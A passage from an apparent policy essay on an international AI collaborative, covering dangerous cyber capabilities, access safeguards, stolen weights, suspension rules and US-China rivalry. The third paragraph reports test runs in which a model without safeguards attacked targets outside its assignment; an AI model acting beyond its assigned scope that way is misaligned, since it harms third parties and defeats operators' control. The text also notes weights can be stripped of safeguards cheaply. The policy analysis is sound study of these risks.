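A collaborative would probably need a strong general-purpose model to find weaknesses in power grids or do the other protective work that Ho and colleagues proposed. They point out that such a model could be exceptionally dangerous in the wrong hands. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software could help someone repair it or break in.

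This was mostly a forecast in 2023, but the evidence from 2026 is more concrete. In June, Anthropic reported in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card (a report on the models' abilities and safety tests) that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm. But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

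Companies have mixed motives when they rate their own models, because a high rating can delay sales but also advertises a powerful product. The UK AI Security Institute's results are more independent. According to The Next Web, in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs of Astra without cyber safeguards, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These figures don't show how often the public version would behave this way, but they suggest that vetting users is not enough, because an honest ministry that ran such a model without safeguards might attack someone by accident.

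A collaborative could avoid some of the danger by sharing a model's results instead of the model. It could use the model to find flaws in members' software, report each one privately to the people who maintain that software, and tell everyone else once a fix was ready. This would make members safer without giving them a model they could use in attacks. However, members would have to show the collaborative their private code, and many defence ministries would refuse.

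Keeping a model secret also protects people only until someone else builds a similar one. Anthropic expected that to happen within a year for Mythos Preview. A collaborative that used that time to repair its members' software would do more good than one that only guarded the model's weights.

### Matching safeguards to access

| Safeguard | Access it suits | Cost to those left out | If a member turns hostile |
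|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | API access to the strongest features | Small organisations wait for approval or never apply | The operator can close its accounts within hours |
| Restricted features | API access for the general public | Honest security teams find that the model refuses harmless requests | It never had the most dangerous features |
| Secure hosting | A copy in the member's country | Countries without a secure site depend on someone else's | The operator can shut down the copy, unless the member has already stolen the weights |
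| Delayed release | Open weights | They wait for months while attackers may already have a similar model | Nobody can take the model back once it is public |
| Exclusion | None | They lose every benefit and gain a reason to build or steal a model | It has no access to lose, so the threat of withdrawal has no effect |

#### A member that turns hostile

Suppose a general seizes power in a member country and orders attacks on its neighbours' banks. If the country had only API access, the operator could revoke that access the same day. But the new government would keep whatever it had already learned, including any list of unrepaired flaws in its neighbours' software, so the operator would have to warn those neighbours immediately.

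A copy inside the country would be harder to deal with. Belfield would have international monitors watch the licensed organisation that held the weights in each country, much as inspectors follow uranium from an enrichment plant to a power station. But these monitors would get less warning than nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors can discover that stolen uranium is missing, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. A thief would also need an enrichment plant to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material, while someone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing.

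Chips that stop working without regular permission from abroad would help only if the general had no other chips. A simpler precaution would be to give members the weights of older models and let them use the newest through an API. If the older model were only slightly better than those anyone could download, the general would gain little by keeping it. The drawback is that honest members would have only an older model to fall back on if a supplier cut them off.

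#### A country that cannot meet the security standard

Many countries would follow the rules but could not protect a model from theft. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant for attacks by capable governments. No AI company met level 5 in 2024, so if a collaborative required it for local hosting, a poor country's health ministry could not qualify.

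The ministry could still use an API, which would be enough for most clinics, but it would remain dependent on a foreign data centre. Reserving machines for it at a secure site in another member country, with legal protection from the host, could reduce that dependence. Estonia already keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg, in a data centre with legal protection similar to an embassy's. The host could still seize the machines, but only by breaking a treaty. Several poor countries could also share a regional site, with donors paying for the guards and engineers.

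A collaborative should therefore judge conduct and security separately. A country that breaks the rules should lose its good standing, but weak security should affect only how a country gets access. Otherwise, a ministry that could not afford guards would face the same penalty as one that sold its model weights to a criminal gang.

### Suspension and expulsion

Members would have to decide in advance what counts as a breach. In Forethought's draft treaty, a non-member stays in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission, and has not used cyberattacks or "other aggressive action" against members. The rule on aggression is unclear, though the training rule is fairly clear. Many governments spy on one another's computers, so a strict reading would disqualify much of the world, while a loose one would let members punish whichever countries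 they disliked.

They would also have to decide who judges whether a member is in good standing. Forethought treats these judgments and enforcement as major decisions, so the United States could block any action against itself. The IAEA's fuel bank divides these responsibilities better. The agency's director general decides whether a country meets the published criteria, while a board of 35 countries considers suspected breaches and can dismiss a false accusation by majority vote. However, a country cannot use the bank while the board is considering a problem with its inspections. That may be tolerable for a power station, which can run for a year or more between refuellings, but under a similar rule for AI, a hospital could lose its service the same day.

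A collaborative could instead let its operator immediately suspend a member's access to the most dangerous features if it had evidence of theft or an attack. An independent panel would review the decision within, say, two weeks, and access would return automatically unless the panel upheld the suspension. Ordinary services for clinics and schools would continue throughout. Longer suspensions and expulsion would need a vote in which the accused country did not take part.

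This would be milder than a complete cutoff, but members might be more willing to impose it. In the earlier example, members imposed a $1 billion penalty on three-quarters of the offenders they caught, which produced an expected loss of $300 million. A $750 million penalty on every offender they caught would deter just as well.

Forethought's harsher alternative would exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade. If most products came to depend on AI, this would amount to a general embargo. The threat might deter countries from breaking the rules, but members would have little influence over a country that broke them anyway. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, despite its isolation. Expelled countries should therefore be able to rejoin by taking published steps, such as admitting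 inspectors and giving up unregistered chips.

### Whether a collaborative would calm rivalry

Countries may race to develop AI because they fear what will happen if a rival gets there first. Ho and colleagues hope that a neutral coalition would ease this fear, which seems most plausible for smaller rivals. Two neighbours that distrusted each other could both join a collaborative and receive each model on the same day. Neither would have to wonder whether the collaborative had given the other a secret advantage, and both would lose access if they started a war.

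One objection is that a joint laboratory would add another competitor. Existing developers might hurry to stay ahead of it, and its own members would want results for their money. The project's size could make this worse. Forethought concedes that the very large training runs it wants would bring AGI sooner, but accepts this in order to gain a lead that would let the project pause. China, however, would see only the larger data centres and would have to trust that the project would pause. Forethought acknowledges that its project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

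This objection applies to some designs more than others. A buyers' club would not add a competitor, though its money would help existing ones grow. A laboratory run by middle powers would add a competitor, and it might reassure its members while worrying the US and Chinese governments. An American-led project might merge several companies' efforts, but it could also replace competition between companies with competition between two blocs.

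Belfield argues that the second bloc would have less to fear from an allied project than from an American one, because the allies would have to share information about planned training runs. They could pass some of it on to China, including edited versions of their risk assessments, without revealing how to build the models. Secrecy has made rivalries worse before. In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more bombers and missiles than the United States, which built more weapons in response. Regular reports might prevent a similar mistake about AI if China believed them, though it would have good reason to ask whether they covered every training run.

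Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let any country buy the best chips once inspectors had verified its safety rules. This would give China something more valuable than reports, and Belfield argues that it would be better for countries outside the alliance than existing export controls, which simply deny China those chips. He models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows countries to export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards, and suggests that countries might have to sign it before joining the allied AI project. Members would then have a reason to police their own chip trade, because they could lose access to both chips and models if they breached the agreement.

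The main objection is that the agreement would divide the world into countries that control the technology and those that must ask for it. Many governments already resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty for this reason, and the fuel bank's designers had to promise that it would not restrict anyone's rights. China might also conclude that the conditions were a pretext for keeping it behind, and spend even more on its own chips. Belfield accepts these risks but replies that they already exist because of the export controls, which are unlikely to disappear.

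His reply supports the agreement over the present controls, but it does not show that China would accept the agreement. China would be more likely to accept if it received some chips early and had a real part in writing the safety rules. The United States and its allies would also have to make that offer while China still needed their chips, because China would have little reason to accept inspections in return for chips once it could make equally good ones itself.
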